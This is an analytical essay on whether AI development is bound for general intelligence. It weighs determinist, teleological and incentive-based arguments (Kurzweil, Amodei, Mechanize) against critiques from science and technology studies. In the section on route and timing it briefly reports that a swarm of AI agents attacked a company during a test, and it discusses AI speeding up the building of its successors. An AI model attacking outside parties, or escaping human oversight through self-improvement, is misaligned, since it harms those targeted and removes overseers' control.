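# Is AI development bound for general intelligence? The claim and its critics in science and technology studies

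## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers dispute the exact definition, and Fisher and Severini, two scholars of government at Georgetown University, deliberately use a loose one like this in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their study of the debate. Superintelligence goes further and means a machine far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many of the people who build AI, and many who worry about it, speak of both as coming whatever anyone decides. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) examine, mostly through history and fieldwork, how people make scientific knowledge and technologies. They tend to distrust claims that any technology is inevitable, and they expect to find choices about money, equipment and goals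 where others see a set path.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated the claim plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" and gave two reasons. First, he wrote, the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that suitable data and enough computing power almost produce it on their own, and its creation was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". Second, he argued that if one company declines to build powerful AI, others will build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

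Amodei claimed that powerful AI will exist and that no workable decision by a company or government would prevent it. He wrote that whether things go well depends on our character and determination as a species. He qualified his claim with "probably" and conceded in a footnote that some uncertainty remains about whether AI will surpass human ability across the board.

### Causes and ends

People conclude that AI is bound for AGI through two different kinds of explanation. One is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. A determinist explains a technology's path by what came before. On a determinist account of the falling price of computation, each generation of chips gave engineers better tools for designing the next, cheap chips made large neural networks affordable, and large networks turned out to do things that small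 ones could not. A determinist can explain these steps without saying where they will end up.

Teleology means explaining a process by the end it is supposedly moving toward. A teleologist would say that computer chips got cheaper because intelligence is meant to spread, and it spreads through cheap computation.

Both accounts leave little room for contingency. An outcome is contingent if it depended on choices or events that could have gone otherwise, such as a funding decision, a war, or an idea of what the machine was for. The historian David Nye has observed that most historians of technology reject determinism, but that it remains influential in public life and can lead citizens to believe they have no say.

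An argument that defeats one of these views may not defeat the other. For example, showing that history has no purpose does not answer someone who thinks that chips, data and rivalry will produce general intelligence on their own.

### How the idea developed

The idea is older than the computer. According to Fisher and Severini, the American historian Henry Adams saw that coal extraction had doubled regularly, and in 1904 he derived from this a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. By 1909 he had extended the law to thought itself, which he believed advanced in a pattern as constant as any law of motion, and he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, a date that has now passed. Much of the later literature repeats Adams's procedure, assuming that a quantity that has doubled for a while will keep doubling and extending the result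 to things that nobody has measured.

AI research got its name from a 1955 funding proposal, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They based the request on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They presented this as an aim to pursue and did not claim that a law of history would bring it about.

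The word "singularity" entered the discussion in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. Von Neumann had spoken of technological progress that "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well defined, as 1/x is not when x is zero. Steady doubling never produces one, because a quantity that doubles every two years is still finite on any given date. To reach infinity on a particular date, its doubling time must keep shrinking. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay by O'Sullivan, also credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would improve their own design, but the words that Fisher and Severini quote from Ulam are about technology in general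 and mention neither computers nor intelligence.

That further idea can be attributed more securely to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in a 1965 paper. If a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, it also surpasses them at designing machines. It can therefore design a better machine, which can design a better one again, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need to make. The argument is conditional, since it describes what follows once somebody has built the first machine but gives no reason why anybody must build it.

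In 1983, the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge published what Fisher and Severini identify as the first statement that the technological singularity was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict how it would arrive, and he called the means "not important". Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three mechanisms: technological progress keeps accelerating, an intelligence explosion begins at some point, and people want an advantage over their competitors so badly that they will stop at nothing to be first. The third mechanism was new, and unlike the other two, it rested on a view of human society rather than of machines.

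Fisher and Severini call Vinge's position "teleological". The label fits his position in 1983, when he was certain of the end and indifferent to the means, but it fits his 1993 paper badly because all three mechanisms in that paper are causes. Critics often conflate teleological and causal claims. O'Sullivan, for example, describes executives who talk like mystics about "cosmic destiny" and, in the same essay, faults the whole tradition for its technological determinism. A reader could come away thinking that mocking the mysticism refutes the mechanisms.

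Ray Kurzweil's work makes the confusion understandable. Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, starts from computer chips and what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. He grants that any single technology grows exponentially for a time and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. But he argues that a new technology then takes over and climbs more steeply, so that the successive S-curves add up to one long exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis has disputed this for years, arguing that the total is itself only the middle of an S-curve. Up to this point, Kurzweil's argument is a determinist one, based on growth curves.

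Kurzweil then extends the chart so that the curve starts at the Big Bang and runs through the first chemical structures, living things, brains capable of abstract thought and human tools. It continues through the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse in the Singularity, and ends with intelligence saturating the universe. He has called this spread of order the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change, and the Singularity our "destiny". Fisher and Severini note that these ideas resemble those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit, a resemblance the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn has traced. Kurzweil still spoke in these terms in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a set of short statements by prominent people in AI, where he said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers".

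### Four versions of the claim

People who call AGI inevitable mean different things by it, depending on which of these earlier ideas they draw on. It helps to separate four versions of the claim, because different observations would count against each.

Kurzweil holds the purpose version of the claim, that history aims at AGI or at something beyond it. A long period of flat progress in both computing and whatever replaces it would damage his law, as would reaching 2050 without a Singularity. The claim of purpose is much harder to refute, because a believer can read any stall as the level top of one S-curve before the next begins, and no measurement could settle whether a trend has a meaning. Kurzweil once answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists. Fisher and Severini cite half a dozen works that accuse him of religious argument or of overstepping science.

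The inner-logic version drops the cosmic purpose but keeps the fixed path, holding that technology develops toward AGI by its own steps, regardless of who is in charge. Amodei's remark about the transistor is one example. Another is a 2021 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in which he wrote that technological progress follows an exponential curve, toward a future that Fisher and Severini quote him as calling "unstoppable". This version can be tested by looking for cases where the same inputs give a different result. If well-funded groups kept adding data and computation and their systems stopped getting more capable, progress would not be as simple as Amodei thinks. It would also count against this version if groups working separately, with the same chips and data, settled permanently on quite different kinds of machine. And if progress halted because investors lost interest,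 that would show it had depended on funding and not only on the technology's inner logic.

In the incentive version of the claim, competition drives companies and states to build AGI even if some of them would rather not. Vinge's third mechanism is the early form of this argument, and the part of Amodei's paragraph about rivalry is the current one. He calls AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization finds it very hard to impose any restraint on it. One cautious company is not evidence against this version, since its defenders predict that a rival will take that company's place. It would be strong evidence against it if the actors who could build AGI, and who stood to gain a great deal from it, held back together for years and nobody replaced them.

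Talk of restraint does not meet that standard. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman said they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. Competitors who feel trapped in a race might well ask for such an agreement. If they kept to it even when it cost them money, that would meet the standard.

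The truth of the incentive version also depends partly on who believes it, because competitors won't race to build something they think is impossible. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be in large part because enough powerful competitors came to think it was. O'Sullivan makes a harsher form of the same argument: money and researchers go to AGI because people expect it, other approaches to AI get too little of either, and the range of possible futures narrows to match the forecast. Both describe a self-fulfilling expectation. If they are right, doubt would slow the race, whereas it would have no effect on a process that really had been under way since the transistor.

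The field-goal version makes the most modest claim, that AI researchers have adopted AGI as their aim and organize their work around it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that public discussion tends to treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the scientists and engineers at the big companies pursue it "as an entirely serious goal". The Dartmouth proposal is this version's founding document. A goal can legitimately explain events here, because researchers' purposes are among the causes of what they do. Evidence against this version would be researchers and their budgets moving to other aims, or companies keeping the word AGI while quietly building something narrower. But even if the field-goal version is entirely true, it explains where the effort goes and does not guarantee success, since people can share a goal for centuries without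 reaching it, as alchemists did.

Most people who call AGI inevitable hold more than one of these views at once, and Amodei moves from inner logic to incentives within a few sentences. Combining them can make the case look stronger than it is. If the recipe were so simple that AI nearly builds itself, the rivalry would hardly matter. But if the rivalry drives development, the outcome depends on how companies and governments behave toward one another, which people have sometimes managed to change.

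### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini sort the participants by how sure they are. Their transformationalists believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society. Strong transformationalists, among whom they count Vinge, Kurzweil and Altman, treat this as certain. Weak ones treat it as likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, their main example, wrote in 2009 that the prospect depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, and he thought both conditions probable and neither guaranteed. (They suspect that the expert surveys on which he later relied had absorbed the strong view already.)

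The skeptics are a looser group. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute this particular forecast. Modis, who reckons he has fitted more S-curves to data than anyone in history, is a typical example. Strong skeptics think that nobody can make such forecasts meaningfully, or that nobody should give them priority over nearer-term questions. The philosopher Margaret Boden held this view, and the economist Daron Acemoglu came close to it when he limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

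Fisher and Severini write that to believe AGI is on the horizon, as transformationalists do, one must think that non-biological intelligence is possible and that we could recognize it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. On their account, a strong transformationalist must be certain of all of these claims. It is fair to ask this of Kurzweil, but someone who relies on incentives alone doesn't need to assume as much, because determined competitors could reach human-level AI through slow and irregular progress, provided that it is possible and nobody stops them.

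Fisher and Severini direct their sharpest criticism at Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and now head of Microsoft's AI division, for his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman distances himself from Kurzweil's movement and rejects the idea of a cosmic plan, but they argue that he avoids giving the universe a purpose only by making technology into a "Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate". In other words, he describes technology as having its own aims and direction, and leaves out the engineers, investors and ministers who actually have those aims.

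The charge is half right. By Fisher and Severini's own account, Suleyman also appeals to demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. These are ordinary causes that involve people, and he is entitled to argue from them. The criticism applies to the passages where he treats exponential growth as an inherent property of technology. He does not write about all of AI that way. In a passage that Fortune reprinted in November 2026, he insisted that AI systems are not conscious and must stay that way if humanity is to flourish. That demand makes sense only if the people building them have some choice in what they build.

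Fisher and Severini's scheme has no good place for the position of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026, Wang announced that superintelligence is arriving soon. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reported that in the same post he attacked a "particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry that portrays superintelligence as inevitable. *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) carried his follow-up, in which he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". The scheme's strong and weak wings measure confidence, but Wang is confident and also thinks that choices matter. Those views are consistent, just as a person can be nearly sure that a friend will take a job and still know that the friend could refuse it.

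### Route, timing and destination

It is not obvious what Wang thinks people can still choose. Since he also says superintelligence is arriving, he most likely means how companies build it and what they then hand over to it. Much of the argument over inevitability is unclear in the same way, so it helps to ask whether a statement concerns the route, the timing or the destination. The route covers the methods people use to reach a technology, who funds them and what form the technology takes. The timing is when they reach it, and the destination is whether they reach it at all. Any of the three may be contingent while the others are not.

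Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told an audience at the University of Toronto that the day will come when AI can do everything people can do. He didn't say when or by what method. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*, which reported the remark, adds that researchers are divided over whether today's neural networks could ever give rise to AGI. Many suggest that the industry will have to move beyond the transformer, the network design that Google scientists introduced in 2017. Sutskever's prediction is compatible with either side of this disagreement.

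Altman and Brockman's proposal is harder to classify. Constantin reports that they want safeguards in place before each increase in AI's intelligence. Read that way, they are proposing to change when AI development reaches its destination, whereas a permanent ceiling on how smart AI may become would change the destination itself.

Amodei's writing in 2026 shows that someone can change his views on the pace and route of AI development without changing his view of its destination. In January he thought substantial slowing was untenable. He allowed only for a slight moderation, in which democracies would deny authoritarian states the chips they need and use the lead to take greater care. By September he had changed his mind, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He pointed out that AI systems had begun to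 speed up the building of their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in the loop. Those limits would restrict one route to superintelligence as well as delay its arrival. His view of the destination had not changed, and he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable".

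Amodei was campaigning for a substantial slowdown eight months after calling one untenable, though he still believed that powerful AI was coming. He hoped that slowing down might add "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If companies and governments managed that, they would have shown that they could choose the timing, but Amodei could still be right about the transistor.

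## Arguments that AI development follows a fixed path

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argue at length from inner logic and incentives, as Amodei did in a few sentences. They claim that physical constraints and economic incentives have, "to a first approximation", already fixed the future course of civilization. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose now. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

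The argument has three premises:

- People discover technologies in an order that nobody chose.
- People cannot hold back a technology that gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage.
- AI that replaces workers entirely will give such an advantage.

Barnett and his co-founders conclude that full automation is inevitable and that the only real choice is whether to speed it up. They write about automation rather than AGI, but Barnett had earlier defined AGI as technology that can substitute for human workers in all labor tasks, so for him the two are nearly the same.

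They have a commercial interest in the conclusion. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported the criticism Besiroglu received when he announced the company, and the essay ends by asking software engineers to apply. The most detailed reply is *Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that work on behalf of individual people. It remarks that people who really thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This objection is weak, because an outcome can be inevitable precisely because plenty of people will work toward it, and a company may still want to be the one that achieves it and profits. Drago also has a product to sell, so the premises have to be judged on their merits.

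### The order of inventions

Barnett and his co-founders call the order of inventions a "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which each invention unlocks others. People could not invent the telescope before they knew how to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they could generate electricity.

The economist Robert Heilbroner made a more careful version of this argument decades earlier, in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technology develops in a fixed sequence, following "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his account, a society must pass through the age of the hand mill before it can reach that of the steam mill, and it must master electricity before it can have nuclear power. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits Heilbroner's article with renewing the debate about determinism among historians of technology.

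Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Most advances are small steps; nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, for example. Scientists also seem able to predict, in general terms, what technology will be capable of in 25 or 50 years. He thought this evidence made his view plausible but did not prove it.

He also gave two reasons to expect technologies to develop in a sequence. The first is that engineers can hardly apply what nobody knows yet. The second is that they are limited by what industry can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast fairly accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit one. Other industries must also adapt their products to a new machine, which takes specialized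 firms and capital that a society accumulates slowly.

These reasons explain why a technology cannot come early, but not why it has to come at all. A steam mill requires metalworking, but a society that can work metal may never build a steam mill. Heilbroner knew this and limited his claim to societies interested in developing production technology. He pointed out that the classical Chinese had great technical skill in some fields but neglected production, and he admitted that scholars knew extremely little about why. The argument has the same gap when applied to AI. The need for fast chips explains why nobody trained a large language model in 1970, but it does not show that today's models lead to AGI.

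Barnett and colleagues make the stronger claim their argument needs, that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that the necessary computing power became available only around 2020. Two years is a short gap, but this is a single case, and they picked it from inventions that did arrive.

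Drago answers that people's decisions supplied the other prerequisites. Google published its design for the transformer, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at the start. OpenAI released ChatGPT even though most people inside the company did not think it would succeed. Drago concludes that such choices have brought general intelligence decades closer. Nobody can test that estimate, because we can't observe what would have happened if people had chosen differently, but it is hard to believe that these decisions made no difference to the timing.

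The essay's other evidence is that isolated civilizations have come up with the same inventions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Both peoples had irrigation, street grids, currency, dyed cotton cloth, the concept of zero, and bureaucracies to collect taxes. Barnett and his co-founders infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem societies face. They also say that distant civilizations developed the wheel independently.

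The wheel is a bad example for the claim that technology follows a fixed path. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, although the Maya built paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draft animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He may be dismissing the historians' explanation too quickly, because a llama that can pull a cart on level ground might still be more useful as a pack animal in the Andes. Whatever the explanation, people had the idea of the wheel and the roads to use it on, but did not quickly develop wheeled transport. The comparison with Spain is also flawed, because only the Spanish had crossed an ocean to reach the other society, so even if both societies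 were on the same path, they were at very different points along it.

Heilbroner's own footnotes also contain evidence against the idea of one efficient method. He quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who studied the sociology of invention and counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner reasonably took such clusters as a sign that inventions have common causes, but they also mean that people who wanted to fly had many ways to go about it. These objections leave only a weaker version of the inner-logic claim, in which prerequisites limit the order in which inventions can arrive, but the route stays fairly open and the timing can slip by centuries.

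### Simultaneous invention

The evidence that inventors duplicate one another's work is better than the evidence about civilizations. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that industry still uses to smelt aluminum. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both built jet engines in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day, February 14, 1876.

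In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later wrote, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern" in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

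These cases count heavily against the idea that technology depends on a few irreplaceable geniuses. Without Bell, we would have had Gray's telephone. But the cases are weaker evidence about whether a society could have taken a different technological path, because the two inventors in each pair usually relied on the same science and had similar customers in mind. The standard for calling two inventions the same is also somewhat loose. Heilbroner called the concept of simultaneity "impressionistic" and referred his readers to a skeptical treatment of it.

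A list of multiple discoveries also has a built-in bias, since it can include only things that somebody discovered. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a chance model in which multiple discoveries are common and many possible discoveries never happen. The idea is that a large number of people are at work, and each has a small chance of making any particular discovery. The number of people who independently make it then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If m is the average number of discoverers per possible discovery, the probability that exactly k people make a given one is

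P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

If m = 1, to pick a value for illustration, about 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. Although more than a third of possible discoveries are never made in this world, a historian living in it would find that about 42% of known discoveries were multiples, and might well conclude that discoveries are inevitable.

Under this formula, Merton's pattern, in which multiples outnumber single discoveries, requires m to be above roughly 1.26. At that value, people would still miss about 28% of what they could have found. Bringing the missing share below 1% requires m to be above 4.6, and then about 95% of known discoveries would be multiples, most with four or more independent discoverers. History books don't report multiples at that rate, although they may undercount them, because scientists often drop a project when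 they read that someone else has finished it.

This model is compatible with the tech tree, and even assumes a stock of possible discoveries waiting to be found. It shows that people can keep inventing the same things at the same time without being bound to invent everything. It also gives every discovery the same m, which is plainly wrong for AI, where companies are spending enormous sums on one goal. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can fairly reply that m is very large in this case, but that reply depends mostly on how many people are trying and how good their chances are, and little on the tech tree.

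### Many developers

*Technological inevitability* (2008) makes the argument from numbers. It claims that once a technology exists, people and organizations see what they could gain from it and invest in developing it. Some fail and others succeed, so over time somebody realizes its potential.

A made-up example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose 20 developers work independently, and each has a 5% chance per year of building a certain technology. The chance that all 20 fail for five years in a row is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. If one developer drops out on principle, the chance is still about 99%. With only three developers, it falls to about 54%, and with one, to about 23%.

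The incentive version of the claim draws much of its support from this kind of reasoning. Even if each developer is unlikely to succeed, it can be nearly certain that one of them will, so a company may achieve little by abstaining.

But the calculation assumes that the developers' chances are independent. Suppose that all 20 use the same method, and that there is a 50% chance that the method cannot produce the technology at all. If it can, each developer has a 10% chance of success per year. Each developer's overall chance in the first year is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds within five years drops from 99% to 50%, and it would stay at 50% even with a thousand developers.

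AI developers are closer to this second case than to the first. Many build on the transformer, which Google published. They buy many of the same chips, and Barnett and his co-founders could estimate when GPT-4 became feasible from one chip company's revenue. They also compete for the same people. Drago writes that few researchers meaningfully advance the field, and he cites Meta's billion-dollar offer to one of them, which Meta reportedly had to raise by half a billion after he turned it down. Developers who raise money from the same investors also share the risk that those investors will all lose confidence at once.

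Shared methods and staff can also make AGI more likely. Once one company succeeds, others can hire its researchers or copy its approach, so a breakthrough may spread much faster than it would among unconnected companies. But a shared supplier also gives governments one place to apply pressure, whereas they would have to persuade or stop 20 independent developers one at a time. The incentive version of the argument therefore answers the objection that one company might refuse well, but it is much weaker against obstacles that affect every developer at once, such as a flaw in the common method, a loss of funding or a limit on chips.

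### The technological completion conjecture

The example covers five years, but if it ran forever, even one developer with a constant 5% yearly chance would be certain to succeed eventually. Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a general claim of this kind. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines it in the entry *Technological completion conjecture* as the hypothesis that all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease".

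The conjecture is only about which capabilities will "eventually" be developed, not when or through which technology. If AGI is physically possible and counts as an important basic capability, the conjecture implies that people (or whoever succeeds them) will develop it as long as they keep working, and no delay could refute this.

It is unclear which efforts must continue for the condition to hold. If Bostrom means science and technology as a whole, the conjecture implies that even a permanent ban on AGI research will eventually fail, as progress in other fields makes the remaining steps easy. If he means efforts toward the capability in question, the condition is not met when people keep to a ban, and the conjecture doesn't address whether they can. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom observed that human social organization has grown in scale and that this creates new opportunities for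 coordination.

Efforts can also dwindle without ceasing. Suppose the yearly chance of success starts at 5% and halves every year as funding and interest decline. It never reaches zero, yet the chance that anyone ever succeeds is only about 10%. For eventual success to be certain, the yearly chances must add up to infinity, and the condition that efforts "do not cease" does not guarantee that. The conjecture therefore requires sustained effort, or growing knowledge that makes up for shrinking effort. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable has to explain why the effort will last.

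### Competition

In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe separated the claims that people call technological determinism. Some concern how far technology develops outside anyone's control, and others concern how strongly it shapes society. He argued that determinists and their critics may both be right, depending mostly on the scale at which they look. A historian who studies one laboratory for five years will see people making choices, while someone who compares many societies over several centuries may see them all end up with firearms and railways.

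Dafoe called his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies can choose freely whether to adopt a technology, but they compete for wealth and security. Those that adopt a useful technology become richer or stronger, and the rest must copy them or risk falling under their power. Eventually, nearly every society that is still independent has the technology. Nobody has to intend this result, or race to be first as the rivals do in Vinge's third mechanism.

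Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, make the related argument that countries adopt new technology to avoid being open to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when competition among states is stronger. They also note that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad. Their argument is therefore about how fast existing technology spreads, and it can't establish that anyone will invent a particular technology.

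Dafoe's mechanism has the same limit when people apply it to AGI. A society gains no competitive advantage from a machine that does not exist. Until someone builds AGI, competition can push governments and companies toward it only through their expectations, and they may be wrong about how close a rival is or how much the winner would gain. Competitive pressure also varies in strength. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist points out that the Amish still exist, whereas in a feudal age stronger neighbors would have conquered a society that gave up so much efficiency.

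Barnett and colleagues base their second premise on competition. They accept that people have restricted some technologies, such as nuclear power, but say restriction is easy when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. For them, the real test is a technology that has no substitute and gives a large advantage, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them.

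Drago objects that proponents of a fixed path have quietly narrowed their claim from technologies in general to those that give a decisive advantage. He also says the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because they can always declare afterward that any technology people gave up was not decisive. The narrowing is real, and it makes the tech tree largely irrelevant to the argument, but it doesn't weaken the version of the claim based on incentives. The charge of unfalsifiability is only partly fair. For instance, proponents discount human cloning because a clone would take decades to become useful, which everyone knew in advance. Critics have answered that copies of the world's best scientists would be an immense advantage even after a twenty-year wait. To settle such disputes, both sides would have to agree on what counts as decisive before they know whether people will give up the technology.

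Drago's best point is that people can create substitutes, which Barnett and his co-founders treat as something that either exists or doesn't. If a decisive technology is one without a good substitute, then people can make it less decisive by building one. Renewable energy, for example, could not compete with fossil fuels on price for a long time. Governments and investors funded it anyway because they wanted to escape the harm from coal and oil, and it now can compete.

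### Full automation

Barnett and colleagues think no one could build a substitute for AI that replaces workers. They illustrate this with a dirty room. One can give a human cleaner a better vacuum or build a robot that cleans the room by itself. The vacuum still needs a cleaner, so the number of cleaners limits the number of clean rooms, whereas a manufacturer can make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues believe the same reasoning applies to virtually every job, and that companies that ignore it will lose to those that don't.

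The example makes a good case that customers would want such robots if they worked well and cost little, but it gives no reason to think that engineers can build them for every job. Barnett and his co-founders assert that a machine can in principle perform any task, but they do not defend the claim. Demand does not guarantee a method. Alchemists never found a way to turn lead into gold, however much people wanted one. The example also does not require AGI, since a robot that cleans rooms need not be able to do anything else, and many specialized machines might together automate much of the economy.

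Drago proposes several substitutes: tools that make human workers more productive, AI models that each serve one person and draw on that person's knowledge, and narrow systems that outperform people in a single field. He argues that people who fear for their jobs would pay well for anything that keeps them employable, and that makers of such tools would have more customers and learn faster from them. He also thinks this market may disappear once enough people have lost their jobs and can no longer afford the tools.

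Drago admits that his plan is speculative and may not succeed. Part of his case has also weakened since 2025, when he relied on the poor quality of AI agents at the time. Less than a year later, Amodei was warning that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. If agents that work alone keep improving, tools that need a human operator will find it harder to compete. Drago has shown that another route is conceivable, but not that companies under competitive pressure would take it. The incentive version of the argument therefore withstands this objection too, provided that the machines turn out to be feasible.

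### Accepting the forecast but not the conclusion

*Human agency at stake* accepts most of what Barnett and his co-founders predict but rejects their advice. It agrees that people discover the tech tree and that automation is inevitable unless a catastrophe destroys civilization or throws it back to the Stone Age. It treats delays as compatible with a fixed destination. Cornelius Drebbel, for example, built a navigable submarine in 1620, but navies did not use such vessels in combat for almost two centuries because good propulsion and life support did not exist yet. On this view, people can still decide who owns the machines, where to use them and who benefits, but most people lack a say because a few own the technology. The "only real choice" is therefore about ownership and has little to do with speed.

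*Water Above the Ocean* objects to the image of the stream. Water tends to run downhill, but there are lakes and glaciers miles above sea level, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The paper also argues that the same endpoint can be reached in very different ways. Britain was always going to lose its large colonies, on this account, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Other critics make the same point by comparing AI development to a car that must stop, whose passengers care a great deal whether the driver brakes or hits a wall.

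According to these replies, the route and timing of AI development matter even if its destination is fixed. They succeed even if every premise about the tech tree and competition is true, because "this will happen" does not imply "we should make it happen sooner". To reach the second claim from the first, Barnett and his co-founders need a further premise, that the benefits of speed outweigh its drawbacks. They offer one in their closing paragraphs, where they predict great material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives.

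The benefits could be real, and in *Water Above the Ocean* the same technodeterminist worries about children who will die if progress slows. But faster development also leaves governments and workers less time to prepare. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, Barnett himself guessed that there was about a one in three chance that human wages would crash below subsistence level within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He expects people could live on investments, welfare and charity instead. That would depend on laws and institutions that do not exist yet, and a country with 40 years to create them is in a better position than one with five.

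## Arguments from science and technology studies that technical paths are contingent

Critics who accept the forecast of full automation still hold that people can choose how AI arrives and how soon. Many STS scholars go further and doubt that technologies have paths of their own at all. They have studied bicycles, missiles, chemicals and keyboards, and argue that paths that look natural in hindsight exist because people wanted them, paid for them and believed in them. Most of this research is older than today's AI. It can show how technical paths form, but the claim that AI's path formed the same way needs a separate argument.

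### The bicycle

The best-known theory in this tradition, the social construction of technology, began as an extension of the sociology of science. The sociologist David Bloor had argued that researchers should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes, a rule that sociologists call symmetry. In the early 1900s, for example, some physicists believed in N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist. Under Bloor's rule, a researcher who explains that belief by wishful thinking cannot explain the belief in X-rays simply by pointing out that X-rays are real.

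Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, argued that just as sociologists should not explain a belief by its truth, they should not explain a machine's success by the fact that it works. Their main example was the bicycle.

The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s was the penny-farthing, which had a huge front wheel and a tiny rear one. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so the only way to go farther with each turn was to make that wheel bigger. A wheel 1.5 meters across carries the rider about 4.7 meters per turn of the pedals. The later safety bicycle had two small wheels and a chain. If the chain turns a 0.75-meter wheel twice for each turn of the pedals, the rider covers the same distance while sitting much nearer the ground. Historians usually describe the penny-farthing as a crude version of the safety bicycle.

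Pinch and Bijker asked instead which groups of people cared about bicycles and what each group saw in them. The young, well-to-do men who rode penny-farthings valued speed and spectacle. Women could hardly ride one in a skirt, and many people thought it improper for them to try. Anti-cyclists wanted to ban bicycles altogether. Pinch and Bijker called this "interpretative flexibility". Groups that understand the same object differently see different faults in it and want different improvements. According to *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a later study, many designs coexisted in the late nineteenth century, all with an equal claim to the name "bicycle".

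Closure comes when the groups stop disagreeing and one design becomes standard. Air-filled bicycle tires are an example. Some riders found them more comfortable, while others thought they were ugly and gripped the road badly. Then cyclists with air tires began winning races, and people who had never cared about comfort accepted the tires as a way to go faster.

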